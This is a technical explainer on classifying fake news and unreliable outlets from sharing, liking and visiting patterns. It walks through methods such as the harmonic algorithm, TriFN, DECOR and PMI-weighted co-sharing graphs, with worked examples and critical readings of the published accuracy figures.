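The second method comes from crowdsourcing, where many people answer the same yes-or-no questions. De Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky (2015), in *Reliable Aggregation of Boolean Crowdsourced Tasks*, proposed algorithms for working out the right answers and tested them partly on data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Such algorithms usually assume that people are right more often than wrong. Tacchini and colleagues couldn't assume this about likes, because a hoax may well get more of them than a true post. They adapted one of the algorithms, the harmonic algorithm, to start from labelled posts instead of that assumption.

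Every user and every post has a value q between −1 (hoax) and +1 (non-hoax). Labelled posts keep a value of −1 or +1 throughout, and all other posts start at 0. The algorithm first calculates a value for each user u from the posts they liked:

αᵤ = A + the sum of all positive q among those posts

βᵤ = B − the sum of all negative q among those posts

qᵤ = (αᵤ − βᵤ)/(αᵤ + βᵤ)

It then uses the same three formulas to update each unlabelled post from the values of the users who liked it. The algorithm repeats these two steps several times, then classifies a post as a hoax if its q is negative.

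The constants A and B keep the values cautious when there is little evidence. With both set to 1, user 1 in the six-user example has α = 1 + 2 = 3 and β = 1, so q = (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Article E gets all its evidence from user 2, so α = 1.5, β = 1 and q = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Two passes give these values:

| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| User 2 | +0.50 | +0.52 |
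| User 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| User 4 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| User 5 | 0 | −0.05 |
| User 6 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Article E | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| Article F | −0.20 | −0.25 |

User 6 has no value after the first pass, just as in logistic regression. But by then F has a value of −0.2, and in the second pass user 6 gets −0.2/2.2, or about −0.09, from it. If user 6 had also shared a seventh article, that article would now lean slightly towards "false", although none of its sharers had shared a labelled article.

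The same mechanism lets an article's value reinforce itself. The algorithm's estimate for user 6 comes entirely from F, yet in the second pass user 6 counts as further evidence against F. If 100 people, instead of one, had shared F and nothing else, F would still be at −0.20 after the first pass, but the second would take it to −0.83 with no new information. The sign, and therefore the classification, would stay the same, but the size of q is a poor guide to how much evidence there is.

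Tacchini and colleagues set A to 5.01 and B to 5 for users, set both constants to 5 for posts, and ran five passes. With these settings, a user who liked two known non-hoaxes gets about 0.17 instead of 0.5. In *Identifying Fake News from Twitter Sharing Data* (2019), Agrawal, de Alfaro and colleagues applied both methods to 5.5 million articles shared on Twitter. They set both constants to 0.02, so a single labelled article takes a user to 0.96.

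Such choices are hard to test. In most machine learning, researchers can try settings on a small sample of the data, but a sample of a network loses many of the links the harmonic algorithm depends on. *Reputation Systems for News on Twitter* lists this as a weakness, along with the difficulty of adding other information, such as the words in a headline.

### The Facebook experiment

Tacchini and colleagues collected 15,500 posts that 32 Italian Facebook pages published in the second half of 2016, with 2,376,776 likes from 909,236 users. Each post was labelled as hoax or non-hoax according to the page that published it. Hoaxes make up 57.6% of the posts, so a method that calls every post a hoax would be 57.6% accurate.

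With 80% of the posts labelled, logistic regression was 98.6% accurate and the harmonic algorithm 99.4%. The researchers were more interested in small training sets, since in practice somebody would have to check each labelled post. The harmonic algorithm still exceeded 99.4% with 0.5% of the posts labelled, or about 80. With about 15 labelled posts, its accuracy was roughly 80%. Logistic regression needed labels on 1% of the posts to exceed 90%.

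Eighty posts from 32 pages is an average of 2.5 per page. Because all posts from a page have the same label, a method can do well here just by recognising each page's regular audience. Tacchini and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on pages with no labelled posts at all:

| | Accuracy with one page held out | Accuracy with half the pages held out |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.716 |
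| Harmonic algorithm | 0.991 | 0.993 |

With one page held out at a time, the harmonic algorithm classified every post correctly on 23 of the 32 pages. Its accuracy was 87.3% on the worst page and above 97.2% on all the others. Logistic regression did much worse because it can classify posts on a new page only through users who also liked labelled posts elsewhere. The harmonic algorithm can carry information from a labelled post to a user who liked it, then to an unlabelled post that user liked, and on to other users who liked that post. It therefore needs the likes on the unlabelled posts while it is running.

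The 99.4% figure leaves out posts that nobody had liked. Della Vedova, Tacchini and colleagues, in *Automatic Online Fake News Detection Combining Content and Social Signals*, put those posts back, and the harmonic algorithm's accuracy with 0.5% of the posts labelled fell to 91.9%. They then added a text classifier for posts with fewer than three likes:

| Share of posts labelled | Text only | Harmonic algorithm | Both |
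|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.835 | 0.919 | 0.956 |
| 10% | 0.937 | 0.966 | 0.991 |

The text classifier was about equally accurate however many likes a post had, while the harmonic algorithm became more accurate as a post gained likes. The text is therefore the better guide for a post that has just appeared.

Della Vedova and colleagues also built a chatbot that used both classifiers, trained it on posts from January to October 2017, and tested it on 230 posts from outside their dataset. Of these, 180 shared stories that an Italian fact-checker had listed as hoaxes, and 50 came from the news agency ANSA. The chatbot classified 81.7% of the posts correctly, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the model had not merely fitted its training data.

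That is weaker support than it sounds, because a program that called every post fake would have scored 78.3% on the same set. The reported precision of 91.0% and recall of 85.0% imply that the chatbot caught 153 of the 180 hoaxes but also flagged 15 of the 50 ANSA posts. False alarms on three in ten posts from a national news agency would make the chatbot hard to use, and its performance is far below the near-perfect scores on the original pages. Part of the drop may come from the likes, because the chatbot ignores users it doesn't know, and new pages probably have more of them.

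### Users who liked both kinds of post

Of the 280,090 people in the Facebook data who liked at least two posts, 74.7% liked only hoaxes and 20.3% liked only non-hoaxes. The remaining 5.0%, or 14,139 people, liked both. Because so few people liked both, a person's earlier like almost always predicts what kind of post they will like next.

Tacchini and colleagues tested the methods on a less divided audience by keeping only the 14,139 mixed users and the 10,520 posts they had liked. Logistic regression reached 91.6% with a tenth of these posts labelled, but only about 56% with a thousandth (about ten posts) labelled. The harmonic algorithm did 3 to 4 percentage points worse.

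The researchers argue that the way they selected these users causes the method to make errors. About 32% of the mixed users had liked exactly two posts, which had to be one hoax and one non-hoax for the user to be in the group. Suppose one of the two is labelled and the other is in the test set. If the labelled post is a non-hoax, the user gets a positive value, which counts in favour of the other post, even though it must be a hoax. Such a user's like always counts toward the wrong label. In the full data, people with two likes had usually liked two posts of the same kind, so the same inference is usually correct.

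The argument is sound, so the test is harsher than ordinary use. But the full dataset is probably too easy, because its pages cover two very different subjects, science and conspiracy theories. In *The Role of User Profiles for Fake News Detection*, Shu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) counted the Twitter users who had shared items from FakeNewsNet, after removing likely bots. In the political part, 6,975 of 140,089 users (5.0%) had shared both true and false items, as had 14,749 of 175,213 (8.4%) in the celebrity part. These percentages include people who shared only one item. The comparable figure for the Facebook data is 1.6%, so mixed users were at least three times as common on Twitter.

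### TriFN: adding publishers, friends and words

Shu, Wang and Liu (2017), in *Beyond News Contents*, built a model that learns from the text, the publisher and the sharers together. They called it TriFN, after the three-way relationship between publishers, news and users. It gives each article and each user ten numbers, none of them negative, and adjusts these until five quantities are jointly as small as possible:

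- Words: ‖X − DVᵀ‖². X counts the words in each article, D holds the articles' numbers and V holds ten numbers for each word. Multiplying D by Vᵀ should roughly reproduce the counts.
- Friendships: ‖Y ⊙ (A − UTUᵀ)‖². A records which users are friends, U holds the users' numbers, T says how the ten numbers relate to one another, and Y selects the pairs of users to compare. Friends should end up with similar numbers.
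- Shares: Σ Gᵢⱼ‖Uᵢ − Dⱼ‖². This is the squared distance between user i and article j, multiplied by a weight Gᵢⱼ.
- Publishers: ‖e ⊙ (B̄Dq − o)‖². B̄D is the average of the numbers of each publisher's articles. Multiplied by a set of learned weights q, it should predict the publisher's political leaning o, which is −1 for left, 0 for neutral and 1 for right. The vector e marks the publishers whose leaning is known.
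- Verdicts: ‖D_L p − y_L‖². The numbers of the labelled articles D_L, multiplied by learned weights p, should give the verdicts y_L, which are 1 for false and −1 for true.

The full objective is the sum of these quantities, each multiplied by a fixed constant, plus a penalty on large numbers. An unchecked article counts as false if multiplying its ten numbers by p gives a positive result.

Gᵢⱼ depends on user i's credibility score cᵢ, which is between 0 and 1. Gᵢⱼ equals cᵢ if user i shared article j and the article is true, 1 − cᵢ if they shared it and it is false, and 0 if they did not share it. If a user with a credibility of 0.9 shares one true and one false article, the model pulls them towards the true one with a weight of 0.9 and towards the false one with a weight of 0.1. For a user with a credibility of 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The underlying assumption is that users with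 low credibility are more likely to spread fake news. *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (2019) presents this assumption as a form of "weak supervision", meaning a rule of thumb that helps when labels are scarce.

Shu, Wang and Liu base credibility scores on how users behave, not on the verdicts. They group users who behave alike and give members of large groups low scores, on the theory that unreliable accounts coordinate and so form large groups. That may hold for organised promotion, but loyal readers of a good newspaper also behave alike. If the six users in the example were grouped by their shares, users 1 and 2 would form one group and users 3 and 4 another of the same size, so all four would get the same credibility score.

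Another gap is that the objective's sum over shares covers only labelled articles. The people who shared an unchecked article therefore have no direct effect on its ten numbers, which depend on its words and its publisher. Shares of labelled articles can still help indirectly by changing what the model learns about words and verdicts. But unlike the harmonic algorithm, the published formula does not carry a label from one article to another through a common sharer.

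Removing friendships and shares from the model lowered its accuracy by 6.1% on one dataset and 10.6% on another. Shu, Wang and Liu removed the two together, so the result doesn't show how much the shares alone contributed.

### The credibility-score model

Chowdhury, Srinivasan and Getoor (2020), in *Joint Estimation of User And Publisher Credibility for Fake News Detection*, use a shorter set of assumptions and learn credibility from the verdicts. They write the assumptions as logical rules, two of which concern users:

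- If a user shared an article and the article is not fake, the user is credible.
- If a user shared an article and the user is credible, the article is not fake.

Similar rules link articles to publishers, and two more tie each publisher's credibility to a trust rating from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, where one exists. The rules are soft, so "credible" and "fake" can take any value from 0 to 1. A rule adds no penalty if its conclusion is at least as true as its condition. Otherwise, the penalty is the square of the shortfall. The model sets these values to minimise the total weighted penalty, Σ wᵣφᵣ, where φᵣ is the penalty from one application of a rule and wᵣ is that rule's weight.

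If c is a user's credibility and t is an article's truth (1 minus its "fake" value), the first of the two user rules penalizes each share where c is below t, and the second penalizes each share where c is above t. With equal weights, the total penalty is the sum of (c − t)² over all shares. This is smallest when each user's credibility is the average truth of the articles they shared, and each unchecked article's truth is the average credibility of its sharers.

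In the six-user example, these averages give E a truth of 1 and F a truth of 0.25. User 5 gets a credibility of 0.42 and user 6 gets 0.25, the same as F. User 6 therefore doesn't affect F's score, and neither would 100 users like them, so the feedback in the harmonic algorithm doesn't arise. However, E gets the highest possible rating based on one user, whereas the harmonic algorithm, with its constants, gave it only +0.2.

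Chowdhury and colleagues compared each user's credibility score with the proportion of false items that user had shared, and found that the two matched well. This check is even more circular than the corresponding one for CSI, because the rules make the score an average of much the same verdicts used to calculate the proportion.

### Results on the same articles

Researchers have tested the credibility-score model, the harmonic algorithm and TriFN on the same two small sets of articles from an early version of FakeNewsNet. One has 182 articles judged by BuzzFeed journalists and the other has 240 from PolitiFact. Half the articles in each set are false, and the engagements are posts on Twitter. Each study trained on 80% of the articles and tested on the rest, and repeated this many times.

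| Accuracy | BuzzFeed | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of words in the article (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 0.734 | 0.852 |
| TriFN | 0.864 | 0.878 |
| Credibility-score model, publishers only | 0.827 | 0.875 |
| Credibility-score model, users only | 0.858 | 0.890 |
| Credibility-score model, full | 0.858 | 0.913 |
| Harmonic algorithm, with text for articles with under three shares (Della Vedova and colleagues) | 0.856 | 0.938 |

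On the BuzzFeed articles, the last three methods and TriFN are within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. A test set has about 36 of these articles, so misclassifying one more lowers accuracy by almost three points. The methods also differ in the kind of mistakes they make, which accuracy doesn't show. The users-only model caught 99.3% of the false BuzzFeed articles, but only 77.9% of the articles it flagged were false.

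The PolitiFact results vary more. Chowdhury and colleagues report that their full model's lead over TriFN is statistically significant. But their test compares averages over repeated random splits of the same 240 articles, so the splits are not independent. They also took TriFN's figures from the original TriFN paper because the model's code was not public. With only 240 articles, sampling error alone is about two percentage points, so the 3.5-point gap could easily be smaller on other articles.

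The comparison suggests that TriFN gains little from its extra components. The users-only model did about as well without using words, publishers or friendships. Chowdhury and colleagues think that sharers provide a stronger signal than publishers in this data because most of the publishers have only a few articles.

### What a share stands for

These methods rest on different assumptions about what a share means, and the difference matters most for people who share false news in order to dispute it. In logistic regression, a person's weight reflects whether the stories they shared in the past were true or false, regardless of why they shared them. A debunker who shares only false stories gets a negative weight, so the next story they share will correctly lean towards "false".

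For TriFN, Shu, Wang and Liu keep only shares without a comment and assume that these users agree with the article. This removes debunkers, but it also removes supporters who added a remark, and it still counts people who shared a link without opening it. Chowdhury and colleagues count shares with and without comments alike, arguing that sharing a false story to disagree with it still spreads it. A person who shares two true stories with approval and two false ones with a correction then has a credibility of about 0.5, which lowers the estimated credibility of every true story they share.

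In the harmonic algorithm, a like or share is a vote that the item is true. Agrawal and colleagues also allow votes against an item. They give each link a sign, +1 for a share or a "true" vote and −1 for a "fake" vote, and multiply q by that sign in all the sums. Suppose the same person has made two approving shares and two corrections, and both constants are 1. If all four count as votes for the articles, α and β are both 3 and the person's value is 0, so their votes on other articles have no effect. If the corrections count as votes against, α is 5, β is 1 and the value is 0.67. The next story they dispute then gets a vote of −0.67.

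Agrawal and colleagues left such votes out of their tests, and ordinary Twitter data doesn't contain them. Someone would have to infer them from the text of each post. The gain might be modest, since Nguyen and colleagues found few denials among the posts about an article. But those few come from people who have shown they can tell true news from false.

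## Linking articles and outlets that have sharers in common

The methods described so far score users first, then judge an unchecked article by its sharers' scores. With the article graph, a researcher can skip scoring users and treat a verdict on one article as direct evidence about its neighbours, in proportion to the number of sharers they have in common.

Linking articles instead of users makes the calculation much smaller. The political part of FakeNewsNet, in the version that Wu and Hooi used, has 497 articles and 143,481 users. A table of all article pairs has about 247,000 cells, while a table of all user pairs would have more than 20 billion. An editor can also easily see which fact-checked articles are linked to a doubtful one.

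The graph's main fault is that popular articles have many sharers in common by chance. Breiger met the same problem in his attendance data. Without a correction, the heaviest links will mostly connect popular articles.

### Observed and expected overlap

Suppose a platform has 10,000 users, and two articles have 1,000 and 500 sharers. The first article reached a tenth of all users. If the two audiences were unrelated, about a tenth of the second article's 500 sharers would also have shared the first, so chance predicts 50 in common. In general:

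expected overlap = (sharers of one item × sharers of the other) / all users

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of the observed overlap divided by the expected overlap. A PMI of 0 bits means the overlap is what chance predicts, and each additional bit means twice as much overlap.

| | Two popular articles | Two obscure articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sharers | 1,000 and 500 | 20 and 30 |
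| Expected in common | 50 | 0.06 |
| Observed in common | 60 | 6 |
| Observed / expected | 1.2 | 100 |
| PMI | 0.26 bits | 6.6 bits |

In the uncorrected graph, the link between the popular pair is ten times as heavy as the link between the pair with small audiences. PMI reverses the order, correctly in this case. Unrelated audiences of 1,000 and 500 would have 60 or more people in common about 7% of the time, whereas the two small audiences would almost never have six in common by chance.

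PMI is unstable when counts are small, though. If only one person had shared both obscure articles, the PMI would still be 4.1 bits, and chance alone produces at least one such person in about 6% of pairs with this few sharers. A collection of 1,000 obscure articles has almost 500,000 pairs, so nearly 30,000 of them would get a strong-looking link by chance.

PMI also doesn't account for how much data there is. If every number for the popular pair were ten times larger, 600 people out of 100,000 would have shared both articles, compared with 500 expected by chance. The PMI would still be 0.26 bits, but unrelated audiences would hardly ever overlap that much.

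Both effects show up in the six-user example. Articles F and C have three sharers each, so the number expected in common by chance is 3 × 3 / 6 = 1.5. They have two, which gives 0.42 bits. F's overlap with D is exactly what would be expected by chance, and its overlap with B is lower than expected. F's only remaining link is therefore a weak one to C, which is false. Article E gets 1.6 bits with A and 1 bit with B, both true, although all of its evidence comes from user 2. The correction has removed most of the evidence that F is false and made E look better supported than F.

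A common variant, positive PMI, replaces every negative value with 0. This discards some information, because an overlap well below chance may be a sign that two articles belong to different camps.

### The likelihood ratio in DECOR

Wu and Hooi's method, DECOR, estimates how much more likely the observed overlap in two articles' sharers would be if the articles had the same label than if they had different ones. It uses the degree-corrected stochastic block model, a statistical model of networks in which the expected weight of a link depends on how well connected its two ends are and on whether they belong to the same group.

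Let s be the expected number of common sharers for two articles with the same label, and d the expected number if their labels differ. Both are proportional to the product of the two articles' total link weights, so both grow with popularity. The model assumes that the actual number, C, follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events:

P(C) = e⁻ˢ sᶜ / C! if the labels are the same

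P(C) = e⁻ᵈ dᶜ / C! if they differ

Dividing the first by the second cancels the factorials and leaves the likelihood ratio:

LR = e^(−(s − d)) × (s/d)ᶜ

A ratio above 1 favours "same label" and a ratio below 1 favours "different labels". Here are two pairs of articles, one of them with ten times the expected overlap of the other:

| | Less popular pair | More popular pair |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if same label (s) | 6 | 60 |
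| Expected if different labels (d) | 2 | 20 |
| Observed (C) | 5 | 30 |
| Likelihood ratio | e⁻⁴ × 3⁵ ≈ 4.4 | e⁻⁴⁰ × 3³⁰ ≈ 0.0009 |

The second pair has six times as many sharers in common as the first, yet its overlap is strong evidence that the labels differ. Each extra common sharer triples the ratio in both columns, but the overlap favors neither conclusion at 3.6 common sharers for the first pair and at 36.4 for the second.

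Unlike PMI, this formula accounts for the amount of data. If same-label and different-label pairs are equally common, the overlaps expected by chance are 4 and 40, and the PMI values are mild, at +0.3 and −0.4 bits. But the likelihood ratio for the second pair is more than 1,000 to 1, which nearly settles whether its labels match.

That is probably too confident. The Poisson distribution assumes that the common sharers acted independently, but audiences contain groups of people who share the same things, such as the followers of a page that posted both stories. Suppose that people always shared in groups of five. The 30 common sharers would then count as 6 groups, compared with an expected 12 if the labels match and 4 if they differ. The ratio becomes e⁻⁸ × 3⁶, or about 0.24, which is only about 4 to 1 in favour of different labels.

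The formula also uses the same s whether two articles are both true or both false. But in Wu and Hooi's data, pairs of false articles have more sharers in common, relative to their popularity, than pairs of true ones. They found the same pattern in four other collections, including articles on the Syrian war, health and Covid-19. They suggest that people who spread false news keep to tighter communities, though the reason may differ between politics and celebrity gossip.

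Wu and Hooi therefore kept the formula's three inputs (the overlap and the two articles' total link weights) but replaced the formula with a very small neural network. For each linked pair, the network produces a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the count of common sharers, so it can weaken links but can't create them. A suspect link with 30 common sharers might end up with a weight of 3. They trained the network together with the classifier that labels the articles, a graph neural network (a model that updates each article's numbers by combining them with its neighbours').

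### What the correction gained

Wu and Hooi built the graph from reposts and kept only users with at least three engagements. This excludes even people who shared two articles once each, who would otherwise have linked those articles. The political data average 1.6 engagements per user, so the filter must have removed at least 70% of users, and the links depend on a fairly small group of regular sharers.

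They trained on the older 80% of the articles and tested on the most recent 20%:

| F1 | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Article text only (the language model BERT) | 0.856 | 0.770 |
| Best model with users in the graph | 0.867 | 0.790 |
| Article graph, uncorrected | 0.902 | 0.878 |
| Article graph with DECOR | 0.948 | 0.903 |

The last two rows give results for the best of three graph neural networks. DECOR improves F1 by 4.55 points on the political articles and 2.51 on the celebrity ones.

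On the celebrity articles, the uncorrected graph improves results far more than the correction does, scoring almost 11 points higher than text alone. Some of that gain may come from recognising the audience of E! Online, the source of the true stories added to the collection.

DECOR's gain on the political test set amounts to only four or five articles out of about 100. Wu and Hooi averaged 20 runs and report a statistically significant improvement. But the test articles are always the most recent ones, so the repeated runs measure how much training varies, not how the result would change with other news. The smaller gain on the celebrity test set is more dependable because that set has about 3,300 articles.

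Wu and Hooi removed the correction's inputs one at a time to find out which ones it relies on. The correction did worse without the overlap and worse without the link totals, so both contribute. Surprisingly, a version that used only the link totals still beat the uncorrected graph in many cases, even though it adjusts each link by the popularity of its two articles and ignores how many people shared both.

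Popularity can help tell true articles from false ones in these data because it differs between them. False political articles drew more engagement from active users than true ones did, while the reverse held for celebrity articles. Part of DECOR's gain may therefore come from learning which kind of article is popular in one collection, and a model that learned this from celebrity news could misclassify political articles.

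Comparing the wording of articles is a poor substitute for this correction. Wu and Hooi tried two existing methods that weaken links between articles with dissimilar text. These scored 0.77 and 0.72 on the political data, well below the uncorrected graph. Two hoaxes about different subjects can have the same readers, and weakening the link between them loses information that the text doesn't provide.

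### When only a few articles have labels

A graph neural network needs a fair number of verdicts to learn from, and for a breaking story there may be a few dozen at most. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-and-Align*, use the article graph without training anything on it. Their method has four steps:

1. They put a blank in front of each article and have BERT fill it in. The probabilities of "news" and "rumor" give a first estimate. They adjust BERT beforehand on the few labelled articles.
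2. They replace the estimates for labelled articles with the verdicts, and round the most confident 5% of the other estimates to a definite "true" or "false".
3. They build an article graph from users with at least five reposts, and divide each link's weight by the square root of the product of the two articles' total link weights.
4. They replace each article's two scores, for true and false, with the weighted sums of its neighbours' scores and its own. They do this twice, then choose the label with the higher score.

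The division in step 3 corrects for popularity more gently than PMI does. In the six-user example, F has one sharer in common with B and one with D. The total link weight is 8 for B, 5 for D and 7 for F, so the link with B becomes 1/√56, or 0.13, and the link with D becomes 1/√35, or 0.17. The division weakens links to popular neighbours but never removes them, even when the overlap is smaller than expected by chance.

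The method rests on the observation that most people with five or more reposts had shared almost only true or almost only false news. Ruchansky and colleagues called the proportion of false news among a person's shares ℓ, and here too the measure is partly circular. The threshold counts reposts rather than distinct stories, so someone who reposted one hoax five times and nothing else meets it and is counted as perfectly consistent.

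Wu and colleagues compared the method with ten others on three collections. Half the articles in each are false, so guessing is right half the time:

| Accuracy | 16 labels: Prompt-and-Align | 16 labels: best other | 128 labels: Prompt-and-Align | 128 labels: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.853 | 0.683 | 0.895 | 0.845 |
| GossipCop | 0.612 | 0.540 | 0.816 | 0.719 |
| FANG articles | 0.594 | 0.569 | 0.644 | 0.619 |

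The political result with 16 labels is remarkable, but it depends on the words the researchers put before the blank. Accuracy fell from 0.853 to 0.736 with "Contains" and to 0.786 with "Article with", though all three wordings beat the best competitor. With 128 labels, the wording changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Someone with only 16 labels has none to spare for finding the best wording, so 0.786 is perhaps the fairer expectation.

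The FANG articles, which Nguyen and colleagues collected, stayed difficult throughout. They have only 1.4 engagements per user, so there may be too few regular sharers to link them well.

When the researchers removed the graph, accuracy fell. One of their examples shows how the graph can help. An article claimed that Donald Trump had been "pronounced dead this morning". The language model had no way to check the claim, and the text step gave the article a 60% chance of being true. But its strongest link, based on readers in common, was to an article that fact-checkers had already found false. After one round of combining scores, the article scored 0.199 for "false" and 0.148 for "true".

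### Grouping outlets by who shares them

Counting how many people share links to both of two outlets gives a denser network than counting shared links to individual articles, because people share an article for only a few days but an outlet gains sharers for years. However, the outlet network treats everything an outlet publishes alike.

In *Characterizing the Social Media News Sphere through User Co-Sharing Practices*, Samory, Kesiz Abnousi and Mitra (2020) applied positive PMI to 639 news sources. Most came from OpenSources, an expert-compiled list that emphasizes misleading sites, and the researchers added mainstream outlets. They collected 31.6 million tweets with links to these sources between September 2016 and February 2017. The most active 1% of users wrote 60% of the tweets, so the researchers counted each user only once per pair of sources.

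They then grouped sources with similar audiences using k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the group with the nearest average. They chose four groups because adding more groups explained little more of the variation.

| Group | Examples | Political leaning of the rated sources |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread news | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Breitbart | All sides |
| Satire and clickbait | *The Onion*, Daily Kos | Left only |
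| Conspiracy and junk science | Corbett Report, Prison Planet | Left and right |
| Fake and right-wing news | Sites imitating ABC News and NBC | Right only |

All the credible sources fell into the first group, but so did Breitbart, many other sites that OpenSources labels misleading, and nine hate sites. Samory and colleagues found that users were posting links to the hate sites in the same tweets as popular mainstream articles. This used the articles' popularity to draw attention to the hate sites, and the method recorded the shared tweets as a common audience.

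NewsGuard's scores confirm that the group is mixed. The group has the best scores of the four, but its median is 32.5 out of 100. An outlet needs 60 to pass, so more than half of the group's rated members fail.

This matters because Samory and colleagues propose extending existing ratings to new outlets with the same audience. The method could warn readers about an outlet that appears among the conspiracy sites, since no credible sources appear there. But appearing beside *The New York Times* is only weak evidence that an outlet is credible.

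The researchers also checked which expert ratings best matched the four groups. The labels "mainstream" and "alternative" matched best on three measures, but only 26 sources had either label. The OpenSources categories matched best on two measures that correct for chance agreement. That match came from only five of the twelve categories: bias, clickbait, conspiracy, fake and satire. Other categories, such as "unreliable", "rumor" and "hate", had little relation to who shared a source.

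Ratings of political leaning matched the groups poorly, although two of the four groups lean entirely one way. One reason is that the largest group contains sources of every leaning, so knowing that a source is on the right isn't enough to tell which group it belongs to. Leanings were also available for only 101 sources from one rating service and 42 from another.

Samory and colleagues argue that an outlet can't easily fake its position in such a network, because it would have to control a large part of its own audience. That is true of a large outlet, but positive PMI makes faking easy for a small one, which needs only a few accounts, and those are easy to get. In the earlier example, six common sharers were enough for a link of 6.6 bits between two items with 20 and 30 sharers.

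A later Twitter network mixes outlets in a similar way. In *Reading Between the Tweets*, He, Rao and colleagues (2024) linked 135,000 users to the 996 outlets they had shared in tweets about the 2020 US election. They used the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with more links inside them than chance predicts. The largest community had 38,900 users, and its five most-shared outlets were Fox News, Breitbart, the *New York Post*, the *Washington Examiner* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The study examined political views and did not rate reliability, but anyone who inferred one outlet's reliability from the ratings of others in this community would be averaging over some very different newsrooms.

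### Site visits instead of shares

People share only a small part of what they read, so some researchers measure audiences by visits to websites. *GREENER* (Shukla, Panayotov and colleagues, 2022) used data from Alexa, a company that tracked web traffic. For any site, Alexa listed the four or five most similar sites and scored each by the visitors and page keywords the two sites had in common, so the links between sites partly reflect content.

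The researchers started from about 1,060 news sites, looked up their neighbours, then the neighbours' neighbours, and so on for four rounds. The final graph had 78,429 sites. Most had no rating, but they connected rated sites that were not on each other's short lists. With one of the methods below, the expansion raised accuracy from 0.575 to 0.682.

The task was to predict whether Media Bias/Fact Check rates a site's factual reporting as high, mixed or low. Shukla and colleagues used two lists of sites from earlier studies:

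| Accuracy | 2018 list | 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest rating | 0.508 | 0.524 |
| Best earlier model | 0.655 | 0.715 |
| Overlap graph with node2vec | 0.682 | 0.672 |
| Overlap graph with GraphSAGE | 0.876 | 0.635 |
| Several graph methods plus text and other features | 0.886 | 0.743 |

Node2vec takes random walks through the graph and gives similar numbers to sites that turn up on the same walks. It doesn't use the ratings, which go only to a later classifier, and its results on the two lists are close. GraphSAGE is a graph neural network that learns from the ratings and from traffic figures. It has the best score by a wide margin on one list but scores below node2vec on the other. Shukla and colleagues suspect that missing traffic figures hurt the neural networks' performance, but a 24-point swing between two lists rated by the same organisation is still hard to explain.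 The node2vec result, about 0.67, is the safer estimate of what the overlap graph contributes by itself.

Alexa closed the service in May 2022, so nobody can extend the graph with the same data. In *MGM*, Manzoor, Zeng and colleagues (2024) identified two problems with the existing graphs: few sites have ratings, and some parts have no connection to the rest. When their method estimates a site's rating, it also uses the ratings of a small set of sites from anywhere in the graph that have similar features and patterns of links. They report gains of about 10% over the same graph neural networks without this step. But the step lets sites influence each other's estimates with no chain of visitors between them, so the gain isn't evidence about common audiences.

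### Diverse audiences

An outlet's audience may offer evidence of its quality even without a comparison with other outlets. In *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020) used the browsing records of 6,890 Americans who had placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). For each site with at least 30 visitors, they calculated the variance of the visitors' positions. An audience of only strong Republicans has a variance of 0, and one spread evenly over the seven points has a variance of 4. An audience split equally between strong Democrats and strong Republicans has the maximum variance, 9, so it would count as the most diverse.

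Popularity was almost unrelated to quality, with a correlation of 0.03 between a site's number of visitors and its NewsGuard score. The correlation for audience diversity was 0.38 after the researchers controlled for the audience's average position. It fell to 0.22 when they weighted people by how many pages they viewed, so much of the correlation seems to come from a site's occasional visitors.

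A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores, which is too little to judge a single outlet by. The slope was almost five times as steep for sites with mostly Republican visitors as for those with mostly Democratic ones. When the analysis was weighted by page views, there was no clear relationship among sites with mostly Democratic visitors.

The signal may be more useful when applied to many sites at once. Bhadani and colleagues took a standard algorithm that recommends sites popular with similar users and added the political diversity of each site's audience. The recommended sites then had higher NewsGuard scores, and the algorithm predicted which sites people visited almost as accurately as before. Scores improved most for people who had been visiting the least trustworthy sites. The researchers warn that a group of fake accounts could visit sites across the political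 spectrum, then visit a chosen site to make its audience look more diverse. Fake accounts could also lower a rival's ranking by visiting it as a politically one-sided group.

### Domains that appear in the same Telegram chats

PMI corrects for popular items but not for prolific sharers. A user who shares 100 articles adds 4,950 links to the article graph, more than 100 users who share ten articles each add combined. Prolific sharers also make the expected overlap too low. Suppose that only 1,000 of a platform's 10,000 users ever share news. Two unrelated articles with 100 sharers each will then have about 10 sharers in common, but the PMI formula predicts 1 because it spreads the sharing over all 10,000 users. The pair therefore gets a PMI of about 3.3 bits even though the articles are unrelated.

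Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, corrected for both. They linked news domains that appear in the same Telegram chats. A chat can be a group or a broadcast channel, so linked outlets were shared in the same chats, but not necessarily by the same person. The researchers compared the real network with random ones in which each chat contains about as many domains, and each domain appears in about as many chats, as in the real data. They kept a link only if the two domains had more chats in common than they did in the random networks.

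After this pruning, 94% of the 4,884 domains in the training data still had at least one link, and the average domain had 153. The reliability scores of linked domains had a correlation of 0.22. This correlation is too high to be due to chance in a network this large, but it is weak, and many links still join reliable domains to unreliable ones.

The researchers then sorted domains into unreliable, questionable and reliable. They tried a classifier with and without the network, first with the text of the articles and then with only the volume and timing of posts:

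| Accuracy | With article text | Volume and timing only |
|---|---|---|
| Without the network | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| With the network (best of three models) | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Always answering "questionable" would be right 45% of the time, so these categories are hard to predict. The best model with text found 101 of the 171 unreliable domains in the test set, compared with 42 without text.

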